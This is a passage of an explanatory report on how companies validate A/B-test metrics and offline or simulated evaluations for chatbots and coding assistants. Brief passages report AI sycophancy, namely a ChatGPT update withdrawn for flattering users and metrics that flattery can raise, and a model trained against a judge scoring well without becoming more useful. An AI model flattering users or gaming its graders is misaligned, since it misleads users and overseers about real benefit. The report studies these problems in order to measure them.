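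Users also change. Chou and colleagues note that some learn to write better requests, while others have a bad early experience and never return, even after the model improves. Later tests don't include the people who left, so they measure each new version on people who were willing to put up with the earlier ones.

AI products also rarely stay the same for months. The forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* counted five announced updates that affected ChatGPT and 92 changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in October 2025 alone. At that rate, a group of Claude Code users kept on the version from the start of October would be nearly 300 changes behind by January. Comparing them with users on the current version would measure the combined effect of all those changes, including their interactions, but not the long-term effect of any one change.

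The separate tests in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* don't provide a direct estimate of the changes' combined effect. Microsoft could have obtained one by keeping a small group of users on Copilot's original three models throughout.

No company appears to have published a months-long holdout that compares versions of a chatbot or coding assistant. The closest evidence is Chai's 30-day retention tests and Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, though the researchers in that trial decided how often people came back. Companies may have run longer tests privately, but doing so requires them to keep the old model running on their own servers and withhold improvements from the people in the holdout. Those people can also try a competitor's newer model, so a long holdout may partly measure how far the old version has fallen behind the market.

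## How can an outcome metric be validated, and how often is it done?

Even a two-year holdout measures only how a version affects the metric. To check whether the metric reflects benefit to users, a company needs cases where it already knows from another source which version is better. It can create such a case by deliberately making the product worse.

### Making the product worse on purpose

*Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes a test of this kind at Bing. For 47 days in early 2011, one arm of a test with 2.2 million users got results from an older, less sophisticated ranking program. Almost every search returned a different top ten, although many popular searches kept the same first few results. People who searched for "yahoo email", for example, saw Yahoo's home page, a how-to article and a Wikipedia entry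 at the top instead of the mail page.

A good metric should show that this arm had the worse product. The metrics differed a lot in how quickly they did so.

| Metric | Result in the degraded arm |
|---|---|
| Query success (a click followed by more than 30 seconds on the page) | Fell at once |
| Distinct queries per session | Rose at once, to 3.66 against 3.57 on the first day |
| Sessions per user | Rose for three days, then declined, with a significant fall only after almost two weeks |
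| Days of use over the whole test | 4.500 against 4.515, a fall of 0.3% |

A company that judged the old ranker by sessions per user after three days might have preferred it. The paper calls the early rise significant in its conclusion, but its detailed results suggest that the difference became significant only later, when it was negative.

Days of use did eventually change in the right direction, but the effect was tiny. The p-value of 0.004 implies a standard error of about 0.12%, so the test could reliably detect a change of about 0.33%, almost exactly the size of the fall it found. With a tenth of the users, it would have had about a 15% chance of detecting that fall. Return visits can therefore be a valid measure of search quality but of little use in a test of ordinary size.

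Song and colleagues also followed about 10,400 users who first made one of some 450 badly affected searches after the third week. Until then, the two arms had behaved alike. Afterwards, users in the degraded arm had 5% fewer sessions at first and up to 20% fewer at worst. The share of their searches that led to a click dropped in the first week but recovered to about the level of the control arm. It recovered because users had switched to easier searches, not because the results had improved. The share of searches that only looked for a familiar website rose from about 40% to as much as 64%. A chatbot's success rate could likewise recover after a bad update because people had stopped giving it difficult tasks.

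A degradation test checks a metric only against the kind of harm that the company introduces. Bad search results waste people's time immediately, and people can often recognise them. Thomas, Scholer and Moffat (2013), in *Fading Away*, compared a commercial search system with a deliberately degraded version and found that searchers avoided choosing the poor results. But chatbot users may not recognise a wrong answer that sounds right. Conversations got shorter when Chai slowed its chatbot down, which showed that conversation length responds to delays, but not whether it responds to errors.

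An AI company could come closest to Bing's test by giving one arm an older model. Replacing a known share of correct answers with subtly wrong ones would test the metric more directly, but it could hurt people who rely on the answers. Testing on paid volunteers who know that some answers may be wrong and get the corrections afterwards would be safer, although people who expect errors may behave differently from ordinary users.

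### Past tests with known answers

Experiments that accidentally made a product worse can also be used to validate a metric. *Measuring Metrics* (Dmitriev and Wu, 2016) describes a collection of past experiments at Bing, including some with bugs known to have hurt users. Staff labelled each experiment as good or bad for users, so analysts could check whether a proposed metric agreed with the labels. One evaluation used more than 100 experiments.

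The labels came from a panel of analysts, who discussed each experiment with the person who had run it. Bing's release decisions alone would have been a poor guide, because the company had released some changes that made no difference to users and had held back good ideas to wait for a better version. The panel looked at user studies and feedback as well as the existing metrics, since labels based only on those metrics would have favoured them over any new metric.

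The main score, label agreement, is

label agreement = max(A, D) / N

where N is the number of experiments, A the number in which the metric changed significantly in the direction of the label, and D the number in which it changed significantly in the opposite direction. The formula takes the larger of the two because a fall is good news for some metrics, such as loading time.

Among the simple metrics, the share of searches that led to a click on an ordinary web result agreed best with the labels. Ad clicks and queries per user agreed better when analysts counted a decrease as an improvement, as one would expect from the earlier Bing bug that raised both queries and revenue. Sessions per user had the lowest score, although it was one of Bing's key metrics. Dmitriev and Wu attribute this to the metric rarely changing significantly in short tests, not to it moving in the wrong direction.

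The method also helped Bing improve its metrics. One metric measured the time until a user's first click, and analysts tried counting only clicks that kept the user away from the search engine for at least 30 seconds. Agreement with the labels tripled, and disagreement stayed the same. When the old and new metrics both changed significantly but in opposite directions, the new one was right each time. By contrast, changing the threshold for a successful click from 30 seconds to 15 or 60 made little difference to five other metrics.

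The agreement score combines sensitivity with validity, so a less reliable metric can score higher. Suppose there are 100 labelled experiments. Metric A changes significantly in 10 of them and matches the label in all 10, so it scores 10%. Metric B changes significantly in 60 and matches the label in 45, so it scores 45%. A company that wants to avoid harmful releases should also look at the share of significant changes that match the label, which is 100% for A and 75% for B.

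Choosing a metric's direction after seeing the results also makes a useless metric look better than chance. If a metric changes significantly in 20 experiments and is right only by chance, the direction that fits more of them will be right in 11.8 on average, or 59%. Analysts can avoid this by deciding in advance whether an increase is good.

The labels may also be wrong. The person who ran an experiment may be biased towards it, and the panel saw the existing metrics, so its labels could still be biased in favour of those metrics. Dmitriev and Wu warn that the labelled collection is not representative, because staff picked experiments that seemed interesting. They advise repeating the analysis on a random sample of recent experiments, but without labels, such a sample can be used only to measure how sensitive a metric is.

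Results may not carry over to another kind of change either. Sigerson and colleagues report that their participants generally agreed that a formula for predicting long-term effects works well only for the class of experiments it was learned from, so one learned from changes to notifications could be very misleading for changes to ranking. Likewise, a metric that gave the right answer for a hundred page layouts would need new checks before a company used it to choose between language models.

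### How much can 24 labelled tests show?

Few AI companies are likely to have a hundred labelled tests of model versions. Suppose a company has 24, and its metric is right in 20 of them, or 83%. If the 24 are a random sample of the tests the company cares about, the exact 95% confidence interval for the metric's true accuracy is 62.6% to 95.3%. The metric is almost certainly better than a coin toss, which would have about a 1 in 1,300 chance of being right in 20 or more of the 24 tests. But it could be wrong in about 5% of tests or in more than a third. Estimating its accuracy to within about 5 percentage points would take roughly 210 labelled tests.

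Comparing two metrics is harder still. Suppose a second metric is right in 17 of the same 24 tests, and the two metrics disagree in five, with the first right in four of those. If the metrics were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 37.5% of the time, so the company has little reason to prefer the first.

The 20 correct verdicts are weaker evidence if the company picked the metric as the best of several. If it tries ten metrics that are each right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, there is about a 69% chance that at least one will get 20 or more right. The errors of real metrics overlap, which lowers this chance, but the company should still check the chosen metric on tests it didn't use to choose it.

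The average can also hide a consistent fault. If only two of the 24 versions were more flattering than their predecessors, the metric could have been wrong about both and still have scored 20. A company worried about flattery needs enough labelled tests in which flattery changed to check the metric for this fault.

### Checking what users achieved

A more direct method is to measure benefit separately for some of the users in a test. For a coding assistant, a company could run hidden tests on the finished code. For a tutor, it could have users take an exam a week later without the chatbot. A specialist could check tax advice without knowing which model gave it. The company has to sample from everyone in each arm, because users who volunteer their work may be the ones who are pleased with it.

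Surveys are cheaper, but they may have the same faults as the metric. For example, participants in Cheng and colleagues' study preferred replies that took their side, and programmers in METR's study overestimated how much time AI saved them.

Expert checks avoid some of these problems but take a lot of time. If experts judge half of all tasks to be successful, the sample-size rule given earlier requires 400 tasks per arm to detect a difference of 10 percentage points. At half an hour per task, reviewing both arms takes 400 hours. Detecting a difference of 1 point would take 40,000 hours. Expert review is therefore best suited to comparing versions that differ a lot, where it can show whether the metric being validated moved in the same direction as the experts' judgments.

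Companies also have to distinguish a relationship across users from one across versions. Song and colleagues used three weeks of behaviour to predict whether a frequent user would have more or fewer sessions in the fourth week than in the third. They were right 72% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and clicks were a better predictor than the earlier number of sessions. This supports a link across users between finding useful results and coming back, but it does not show the same link across versions.

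Such a link may not hold across the versions that an A/B test compares, as with the sleeping pill and the depression score. For example, people who click a lot also tend to buy a lot, but misleading headlines can raise clicks while reducing purchases.

### Checking for flattery and length

A metric should respond only to benefit. To test whether it responds to flattery, a company can give two arms the same answers but add praise in one. To test whether it responds to length, the company can have a second model pad the replies in one arm without adding information. In both tests, people who don't know the purpose should check that the substance doesn't differ between arms. If the metric rises with praise or padding, it is responding to something other than useful content. A fall with padding may mean the metric is working properly, since padding wastes users' time.

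To show that the metric is immune to flattery, the company has to decide how large a change in it is tolerable and then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit, not just that the result is non-significant. If half of users return and the company can tolerate a change of 0.2 percentage points in either direction, it needs about 1.3 million users per arm for an 80% chance that the interval lies within the limit, even if flattery has no effect. With a limit of 0.5 points, it needs about 210,000 per arm.

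Combining this test with a degradation test would reveal what an ordinary A/B test could not: the weights in the earlier imaginary metric, which were 0.5 for benefit and 0.4 for agreeableness. A version that raised agreeableness by 5 points and left benefit unchanged would raise the metric by 2 points, and a version that lowered benefit by 5 points and left agreeableness unchanged would lower it by 2.5. From these results, the company could tell that its metric gives agreeableness almost as much weight as benefit.

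It is hard to change only one thing. Adding praise to a reply also makes it longer, and a warmer tone may help someone who is upset. The test also covers only the faults that someone has thought of. A metric that passes can still become less valid once teams start trying to raise it. Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2024), writing from their experience with search at Microsoft, list practical things to consider about a metric, including its cost, how easily staff can trace the cause of a change, and what people will do when the metric becomes a goal.

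### Why unrelated metrics can appear to move together

A company with hundreds of past tests can try to validate a metric without labels by checking whether versions that raised it also raised a better measure of benefit. This comparison can mislead because both measurements usually come from the same users.

Suppose the company wants to know whether days of use reflect the number of tasks that users complete. Heavy users score high on both, and the correlation across users is 0.6. The company then runs 200 tests in which the two versions are identical. When chance puts more heavy users in one arm, that arm shows both more days of use and more completed tasks. Across the 200 tests, the difference between arms in days of use will therefore have a correlation of about 0.6 with the difference in completed tasks, even though there was no treatment effect on either.

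In general, when a company compares the measured effects on two metrics across tests,

observed covariance = covariance of true effects + covariance of chance errors

*Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) shows that running more tests doesn't remove the second term. That term depends on the number of users in each test, so more tests of the same size only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

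The error can even hide a harmful relationship. Suppose true effects on each metric have a variance of 1 and a covariance of −0.5, so versions that raise days of use tend to reduce completed tasks. The chance errors have a variance of 4 and a correlation of 0.6, so their covariance is 2.4. The observed covariance is then −0.5 + 2.4 = 1.9, and each observed variance is 1 + 4 = 5. The correlation across tests is 1.9/5 = 0.38, so days of use look like a reasonable guide to completed tasks when they are a bad one. With ten times as many users in every test, the correlation would be −0.19, which has the right sign but is still weaker than the true correlation of −0.5.

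Companies can check for this problem using data they already have. Sigerson and colleagues describe placebo experiments, in which analysts take real tests and randomly reshuffle the treatment and control labels among users. Any relationship between metrics that remains across the reshuffled tests comes from shared error. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments*, a paper from LinkedIn, describes using the correlation between two metrics across users to calculate how often both would be significant by chance.

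### Splitting each test in two

Shared error arises because both measurements come from the same people, so analysts can remove it by using different people for each. They randomly split each test's users into two halves, each with users from both arms, and estimate the effect on days of use in the first half and the effect on completed tasks in the second. If the first half's treatment arm happens to have too many heavy users, the estimate from the second half is unaffected. Both halves test the same version, so any relationship that remains across tests must come from the versions' true effects.

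In the example, the expected covariance between the effect on days of use in one half and the effect on completed tasks in the other is −0.5, the true value. The covariance between the two halves' effects on days of use gives the true variance of that effect, which is 1, and the same calculation for completed tasks also gives 1. The estimated true correlation is therefore −0.5/√(1 × 1) = −0.5.

This removes the bias but leaves a lot of noise, because each estimate uses only half of the users. Even if the analysts swap the roles of the halves and average the two results, 200 tests would give a covariance of −0.5 with a standard error of about 0.5, so the company could not tell whether the relationship was negative. With 5,000 tests, the standard error would be about 0.1.

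Bibaut and colleagues use a related method that wastes less data. They leave out one user at a time, estimate the effect from everyone else, and combine that estimate with the outcome of the user they left out. This keeps chance variation in a user's outcome from affecting both sides of the comparison. In the example, this would reduce the standard error from 0.5 to just under 0.4 with 200 tests. Netflix has used such methods to build a formula for predicting long-term outcomes.

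But removing shared error doesn't always lead to a better choice of metric. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) studied 262 experiments at the online fashion retailer Zalando to rank 69 candidate metrics by how well they track a slow and noisy business outcome. Splitting each experiment showed that candidates with more shared error also tended to track the outcome better (rank correlation 0.65), so subtracting the shared error removed some useful information and left most of the noise.

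Provenzano then simulated the same situation with known true effects. The uncorrected ranking ordered 81.7% of candidate pairs correctly. Two methods that removed all the shared error got 73.0% and 64.3% right. A milder method, which adjusted only for noise in the candidate metric, did best at 85.4%. When Provenzano removed the shared error from the simulation itself, the uncorrected ranking fell to 60.2% and most of the corrections did better, so the finding depends on shared error being informative.

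The shared error was probably informative at Zalando because metrics that were closely related across customers also tended to be related across versions. The same would not be true of a metric that flattery can raise, if flattery brings people back without helping them. A company that wants to know whether such a metric reflects benefit at all should remove the shared error, even if it then needs many more tests. Keeping the error makes more sense when a company only has to rank plausible candidates and has checked on split tests that the error is informative.

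Provenzano also found that companies can overestimate the gain from their choice of metric. The estimated gain from choosing a metric without correction was 0.249 when the decision and its payoff came from different customers' data, but 0.562 when both came from the same customers. Any company that validates a metric on the users whose data helped select it may be making the same error.

### How often do companies do this?

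Nobody appears to have counted how many A/B tests use a validated metric. In *A/B Testing*, Quin, Weyns and colleagues (2023) reviewed 141 studies, found mainly through a search in October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. They recorded 18 items for each, including its metrics and statistical methods, but not whether anyone had checked that the metrics measured what they were supposed to.

The review's counts show which metrics a validation check would have to cover. Of 493 uses of a metric, 225 concerned engagement, such as sessions or time on a site, 82 concerned clicks, and only 17 concerned user feedback, such as complaints or written comments. The review also counted 60 reports of people choosing a test's duration while designing it, but only six of people analysing or setting up its metrics. Authors may not have mentioned such work, so the small number is weak evidence that it was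 rare.

Published work on validation comes mostly from a few large companies. By 2016, Bing's system had been in use for several years, and more than a dozen staff used it each month. Dmitriev and Wu believed their 2016 paper was the first to focus on comparing metrics in controlled experiments. *Data-Driven Metric Development for Online Controlled Experiments* (Shi, 2016) presented seven lessons on developing metrics. Bing's metrics were therefore an exception to the 2019 complaint by Welty and colleagues that people evaluate little about A/B tests besides scale.

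More recent methods from Netflix, Google, Booking.com and Zalando mainly check whether a quick metric predicts a slower one that the company cares about, such as retention or revenue. These checks are useful, but they do not show that the slower metric reflects benefit to users. Bing's labels are unusual because they record a panel's judgment of whether a change was good for users.

Published tests of AI versions offer much less information about metric validation. The table covers the four products whose tests and metrics the earlier sections describe in most detail.

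| Product | Main metrics | Evidence on whether they reflect benefit to users |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Accepted suggestions, retained characters, repeat use | Mixed. Internal testers found misplaced and duplicated code that the metrics had missed. A survey of 25 users had no control group. |
| Meta's character chatbot | Days of use, activity of engaged users | None from the A/B tests. Meta graded the quality of replies separately, on fixed prompts. |
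| Chai | Conversation length, retention | Limited. Conversations got shorter when the chatbot was slower, but the version with the longest conversations did not have the best retention. |
| ChatGPT, April 2025 update | Thumbs ratings, choices between replies, patterns of use | Negative. Users seemed to like a version that OpenAI withdrew days after its release for being sycophantic. |

None of the four published a set of past tests with agreed answers, or showed that flattery does not affect its metrics. The most informative evidence on Copilot and ChatGPT came from failures that people noticed by other means. Chai's delays come closest to a planned degradation test, but Chai was studying the effect of speed, not validating a metric.

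Researchers have examined AI benchmarks more systematically. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Of these, 53.4% gave some evidence of construct validity, by a generous standard that included papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 35.2% compared their benchmark with others for a similar ability, 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. When two reviewers assessed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

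*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies two of the checks that Jacobs and Wallach list, convergent and discriminant validity, to 56 benchmarks. A similar study of A/B metrics would need results from many tests at several companies, and companies rarely publish such results.

No figure comparable to the 53.4% exists for A/B tests. Significance tests are the usual way to analyse an A/B test, whereas five in six benchmark papers used neither statistical tests nor uncertainty estimates. Benchmark papers thus often include an argument that their measure is valid but don't state how precise it is, while published A/B tests of AI versions tend to report precision without arguing for validity.

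Companies may validate their metrics without publishing the results, so a lack of published reports does not prove that they skip validation. They have good reasons not to publish, because a validated metric is valuable to competitors and a failed one is embarrassing. Even Dmitriev and Wu withheld the definitions of Bing's best metrics.

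## Can offline tests or simulated users check or replace an A/B test?

Few companies have a collection of past tests with known right answers. Metrologists face a similar problem, since they hold that true values are unknowable, but they can compare instruments with each other. If two thermometers that work on different principles show the same temperature, a fault in either is less likely. A company can likewise compare an A/B test with an offline evaluation, simulated users or votes from the public. But agreement means little if both instruments share a fault, as when two clocks follow the same wrong time signal.

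In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) gives an example from Squoosh, a company that sells predictions of A/B test results. Language models looked at screenshots of two versions of a web page and picked the one they expected to win. On 159 real tests, two models agreed with each other at 0.74, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, but each agreed with the actual results at only about 0.2. Fifteen people with at least two years' experience of A/B tests did no better, agreeing with each other at 0.53 but being right only 48.5% of the time. Dooskin's explanation is that people and models have learned the same folk wisdom about what ought to win. Collecting more votes hardly helps, because 16 votes from one model carry about as much information as two independent ones.

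### Do offline scores predict live results?

Microsoft's Copilot team compared five offline benchmarks with the results of its A/B tests. One replays recorded editing sessions and scores the model's suggestions. Another removes a piece of a program and runs tests on the model's replacement. A third records how often the model makes a suggestion and in what form, and a fourth uses past suggestions to estimate which ones programmers would accept. The fifth is the set of 19 known failures described earlier.

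*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* compares offline and online results for the 20 candidates that completed an A/B test. The team analysed the project's two steps separately, so most correlations rest on only 8 to 10 tests. None of the highlighted correlations was significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and some changed sign between steps. For example, candidates that more often made no suggestion offline tended to have more retained characters online in the first step (a rank correlation of 0.24 at 30 seconds) but fewer in the second (−0.31).

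The fourth benchmark did best. Candidates with a higher ratio of predicted acceptances to rejections had fewer dismissals in both steps, with correlations of −0.71 and −0.45, although the second could be anywhere from −0.92 to +0.34. In the replayed sessions, by contrast, candidates with higher total scores had more dismissals, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.60. These candidates also showed more suggestions, so the benchmark may partly reward a model for making more suggestions, whether or not programmers want them.

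This is weak evidence that offline scores are useless. With ten tests, a true correlation has to be about 0.8 to have an 80% chance of being significant, even without any correction. The team had also used offline scores to help choose which candidates to test, and leaving out the lowest-scoring ones can hide a relationship. However, the same kind of language-model judge helped score the benchmarks and reward the model during training, so a model could learn to score well with this judge without becoming more useful to programmers.

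The digital bank Nubank got a much more encouraging result. Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, compared 11 versions of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries. They report a strong correlation between offline failure rates and customer satisfaction, but give no coefficient. The two best versions had failure rates 20 to 25 percentage points below the first version's, and satisfaction rose by up to 37 points. Satisfaction rose very little for a version that barely improved offline.

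These differences are much larger than those in most A/B tests. Nubank's first version could only look up articles or pass the customer to a person, while later ones could track a card and order a replacement. Even crude instruments should give matching results for a change that large. Nubank also used the offline scores to reject weak versions before they reached customers, so nobody knows how many good versions it rejected by mistake.

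The relationship between offline results and satisfaction may also differ between products. In Nubank's debt-management agent, offline failures fell by 3.5 points and satisfaction rose by 40 points. In its credit-limit agent, two kinds of failure fell by 15 and 11 points, but satisfaction rose by 4.5 points. The two agents were evaluated differently, so these point changes aren't directly comparable.

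### When is an offline gain enough for a release?

In a November 2026 post on Spotify's engineering blog, *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg asked when a company could release a change without an A/B test and still keep the risk of harm low. The company has to know whether larger offline gains went with larger online gains across many past changes. An automatic grader's agreement with people about individual replies isn't enough.

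Measurement noise can make a strong relationship look weak. In Schultzberg's example of a customer-support agent, the true offline effect of a change explains 60% of the variation in its true online effect, but a simple analysis finds only 24%. The paper behind the post, Schultzberg's *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), shows why. The share of variation explained is

explained share = covariance² / (offline variance × online variance)

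The true offline effects have a variance of 4 (in squared percentage points) and the true online effects a variance of 0.09. The squared covariance is 0.216, so the share is 0.216 / (4 × 0.09) = 60%. A company sees only estimates of these effects, and noise raises the offline variance from 4 to 5 and the online variance from 0.09 to 0.18. The covariance stays the same because the stored prompts and the live users are separate and their errors are independent. The apparent share is therefore 0.216 / (5 × 0.18) = 24%.

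The correction is to subtract the noise from each variance before calculating the share, but this needs many past changes. In a simulation with 200 changes, a true share of 50%, and as much noise as real variation in each measure, the corrected estimate was typically off by about 17 percentage points.

Even a true share of 60% would not let the company skip most of its A/B tests. If it accepts a 10% risk that a released change fails to help, it can release changes with a measured offline gain of at least 2.94 points and reject those with a loss of at least 3.02. It would then release 14% of changes and reject 6% without an A/B test, but the other 80% would still need one. For example, a change with an offline gain of 2 points has about a 19% chance of failing to help online.

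These figures assume that the grader has the same error rates for both versions. Suppose the old version gives good answers to 63% of prompts and the new one to 65%. The grader passes 90% of the old version's good answers but only 87% of the new one's, perhaps because it is biased against the new style, and wrongly passes 5% of bad answers from either. The old version then scores 0.90 × 63 + 0.05 × 37 = 58.55%, and the new one 0.87 × 65 + 0.05 × 35 = 58.30%. The better version appears worse, and adding prompts would only make the company more confident in the wrong result. People have to check a sample of answers from both versions to detect this difference in error rates.

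A company must also avoid mixing different kinds of change. Schultzberg constructs two groups of changes in which offline and online effects are unrelated within each group, but one group has higher averages on both. Pooling the groups gives an explained share of 81%, even though offline effects don't help predict which change within a group is better.

When a company releases changes based on offline scores alone, it no longer learns how those changes perform online, so the scores could stop predicting online results without anyone noticing. Schultzberg recommends running an A/B test on a random sample of the changes that would otherwise be released without one.

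When the method was applied to 183 headline tests from Upworthy, it sent every change to an A/B test. The offline score was a language model's rating of how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was clicks. Both measurements were fairly precise, but the corrected explained share was only 2.3%. A headline would have needed to gain 134 points on a 100-point scale to be released without a live test. This is unsurprising because clarity and clicks are different things, but it shows that the method can detect an unsuitable offline score.

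### Replacing users with language models

Offline evaluations grade a model's outputs. A more ambitious approach simulates its users. The company gives a language model a description of a user and one version of a product, and the model responds as that user might. The company repeats this for many simulated users and both versions, then compares the results as it would in an A/B test with real users.

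The simulated users don't have to behave exactly like real ones. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, treat their responses as surrogates for human outcomes. As with a surrogate index, the company learns a formula from past tests and applies it to the new one. Here the formula predicts a human outcome from a simulated response and a user's characteristics. This recovers the effect on humans if the same two conditions, surrogacy and comparability, hold. Surrogacy fails if, say, a new chatbot is slower and real users leave, while simulated users read only the text. Comparability might fail if the company applied a formula learned from changes of wording to a chatbot that has gained a memory.

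Past tests with human results can refute surrogacy. The company fits the formula on some of the data, uses it to predict the rest without using the version as an input, and averages the errors in each arm. If surrogacy holds, both averages should be close to zero. If the formula predicts that 50% of users will return in each arm, but 53% of those with the new version do, the version affected people in a way that the simulation missed.

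Passing this check shows only that the formula worked for past changes. For a new kind of change, the company has no human results to check against, and that is where a simulation would save the most. Persson and colleagues conclude that the conditions are hardest to justify where simulation promises the greatest benefit. A simulated test is correct only if its assumptions hold, unlike an A/B test on people, which is correct by design because the company controls the randomisation.

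Persson and colleagues tried the method on 417 Upworthy tests in which one headline was a question and the other wasn't. Questions lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points. The language model's raw predictions implied a fall of 0.045 points, or 39% of the measured effect, and the best formula raised this to 0.079 points, or 68%. They describe the gap as closed because the remaining difference could be due to chance, but about a third of the effect is still missing, and some of that shortfall may be real. They also calculated a worst-case limit on the error when the old and new data overlap poorly. The limit was 3.3, which is uninformative because click rates lie between 0 and 1, so the error can't exceed 1 anyway.

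### How well do the predictions do?

Several recent studies compare such predictions with the results of finished A/B tests. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, Amazon, 2026) simulated 67 marketing tests, and *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (Benomar, Perelli and colleagues, Amazon, 2026) simulated 40. *Squoosh Bench* (Pasula, Dramiga and colleagues, Squoosh, 2026) simulated shoppers for 318 website tests, and Dooskin's main experiment covered 330.

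| Study | Result | Benchmark for comparison | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hut and Masoero | Right direction in 70% of tests | 57% for always predicting a gain | None |
| Benomar and colleagues | Right direction in 75% of tests of clicks and 80% of tests of subscriptions | 50% for guessing | None, but the researchers left out tests with unclear results |
| Dooskin | Agreement of 0.14 on all tests, 0.29 on the most confident calls | 0 for guessing | 51% of tests, if only confident calls count |
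| Pasula and colleagues | 84.0% right with three possible outcomes; 90.2% right when the model named a winner | 43.1% for always choosing the new version | No winner named in 26.1% of tests |

Hut and Masoero's 70% is weak evidence for their simulator, because it tends to predict gains and most of the real results were gains. The real effects were also so small that a second run of the same A/B tests would have agreed with the first about the direction only 69% of the time, so the results are too noisy to show whether the simulator is any good. The simulated users also reacted much more strongly than real customers. A correction based on behaviour before the test greatly reduced this exaggeration in the 16 tests where the researchers tried it.

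Benomar and colleagues got their best results when each simulated user saw both versions side by side and rated them. When the simulated users saw the versions separately, as people do in an A/B test, accuracy was only 40% to 45%. They picked the best question format using the same 40 tests, which probably overstates its accuracy. Each percentage is based on only 20 tests, and 15 right out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy between 51% and 91%.

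Letting the model abstain seemed to help Dooskin's judges, but a check on other tests did not confirm it. In that check, the judges got 75.8% of their 33 unanimous calls right, while always choosing the new version would have got 93.9% right. Dooskin considers the check too small to settle whether abstaining helps.

Pasula and colleagues got far better results than the rest. Their model, which Squoosh trained on records of people browsing websites, predicted that the new version would win in 126 tests, and it was right in 118 of them. General-purpose models predicted only 51% to 62% of the outcomes correctly. But the tests are private, and the researchers don't know how much the tested websites overlap with those in the training data.

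The tests also produced a clear winner unusually often, in 79% of cases. Suppose that at another company 10% of new versions win, 10% lose and 80% of tests are inconclusive. If the model's error rates for each outcome stayed the same, only about 63% of the versions it favoured would win, instead of 94%.

None of these four studies compared versions of an AI model. Simulating a chatbot's users would mean having one language model react to another, and Schultzberg notes that language models acting as judges can favour their own output. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) found that simulated users who start with identical descriptions can become different people when they react to different versions, which undoes the benefit of random assignment. One check is to ask them about something the version can't change, such as their race, and see whether the answers differ between arms.

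### Fewer candidates in the live test

A simulation can still help a company choose what to test. Suppose 10 of its 100 candidates are real improvements and the rest change nothing. A simulated screen that passes 70% of the good candidates and 30% of the useless ones leaves 7 good and 27 useless, so the company runs 34 A/B tests instead of 100. By the formula given earlier, with 80% power, the share of wins that are false falls from 22% to about 11%. However, the screen also rejects three good candidates, which never reach a user. Hut and Masoero warn that these may be the ones that help people the simulator portrays badly, such as infrequent customers.

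*Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) describes how to use the same predictions in the analysis of a live test. The estimate still comes from real users, and the confidence interval narrows more when the predictions correlate better with their actual responses. As with CUPED, a correlation of 0.3 would reduce the variance only modestly, by at most about 9%.

### Running the new model out of sight

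Instead of simulating users, a company that only wants to know how a model would answer today's requests can run the shadow comparison that Chou and colleagues describe. The candidate model answers live requests, but users don't see its answers. These requests are more current than stored prompts, and a bad answer can't harm anyone.

A shadow comparison also needs less data, because both models answer the same requests. If graders pass 80% of replies, an ordinary comparison needs about 25,600 replies per arm to detect a difference of 1 point. A shadow comparison needs only about 10,000 requests if the two models' results on the same request have a correlation of 0.6. However, the company has to pay for a second reply to each request.

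A shadow comparison works best for single replies. In a longer conversation, the user responds to the reply on the screen, so the hidden model has to continue from the other model's words, which can introduce the distortions that Khraishi and colleagues measured. The company also can't let a hidden agent send emails or change files, so it has to simulate the consequences of those actions. Someone still has to grade the replies, with the same risk of bias as in an offline evaluation. The method works well for finding crashes, needless refusals and rising costs before a live test, but it can't show whether users come back.

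### Votes from the public

On public voting sites such as LMArena, visitors type a request, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into ratings. The probability that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning 64% of votes, excluding ties, and a lead of 10 points means winning 51.4%. Detecting a 10-point gap reliably would take about 9,500 votes between the two models.

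Unlike most A/B tests, these votes can compare models from competing companies. The voters also don't work for any of those companies. But they may not ask for the same things as a product's own users, and they tend to favour long, elaborately formatted replies. In 2024, LMArena responded with a version of its ranking that adjusts statistically for length and formatting, which moved several models up or down. The adjustment can't remove other influences, such as flattery or a confident tone, unless someone measures them.

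Companies can also test several versions privately on the site. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private versions from Meta before its Llama 4 release, and argued that publishing only the best of many results inflates a company's rating, another case of the winner's curse. LMArena replied that it publishes ratings only for models that companies release, and that private testing helps them find the version people prefer. Collecting fresh votes after the choice would remove the statistical inflation, but the company would still have selected its model for what pleases voters.

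For Llama 4, Meta advertised the LMArena rating of an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version it released for download. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and it changed its rules. The downloadable version ranked much lower when LMArena added it.

A company choosing its next model can use public votes as an inexpensive way to drop candidates whose replies people clearly dislike. Votes are less suited to choosing among the remaining candidates, because a vote records only an immediate preference, and the voter may never use either model again.
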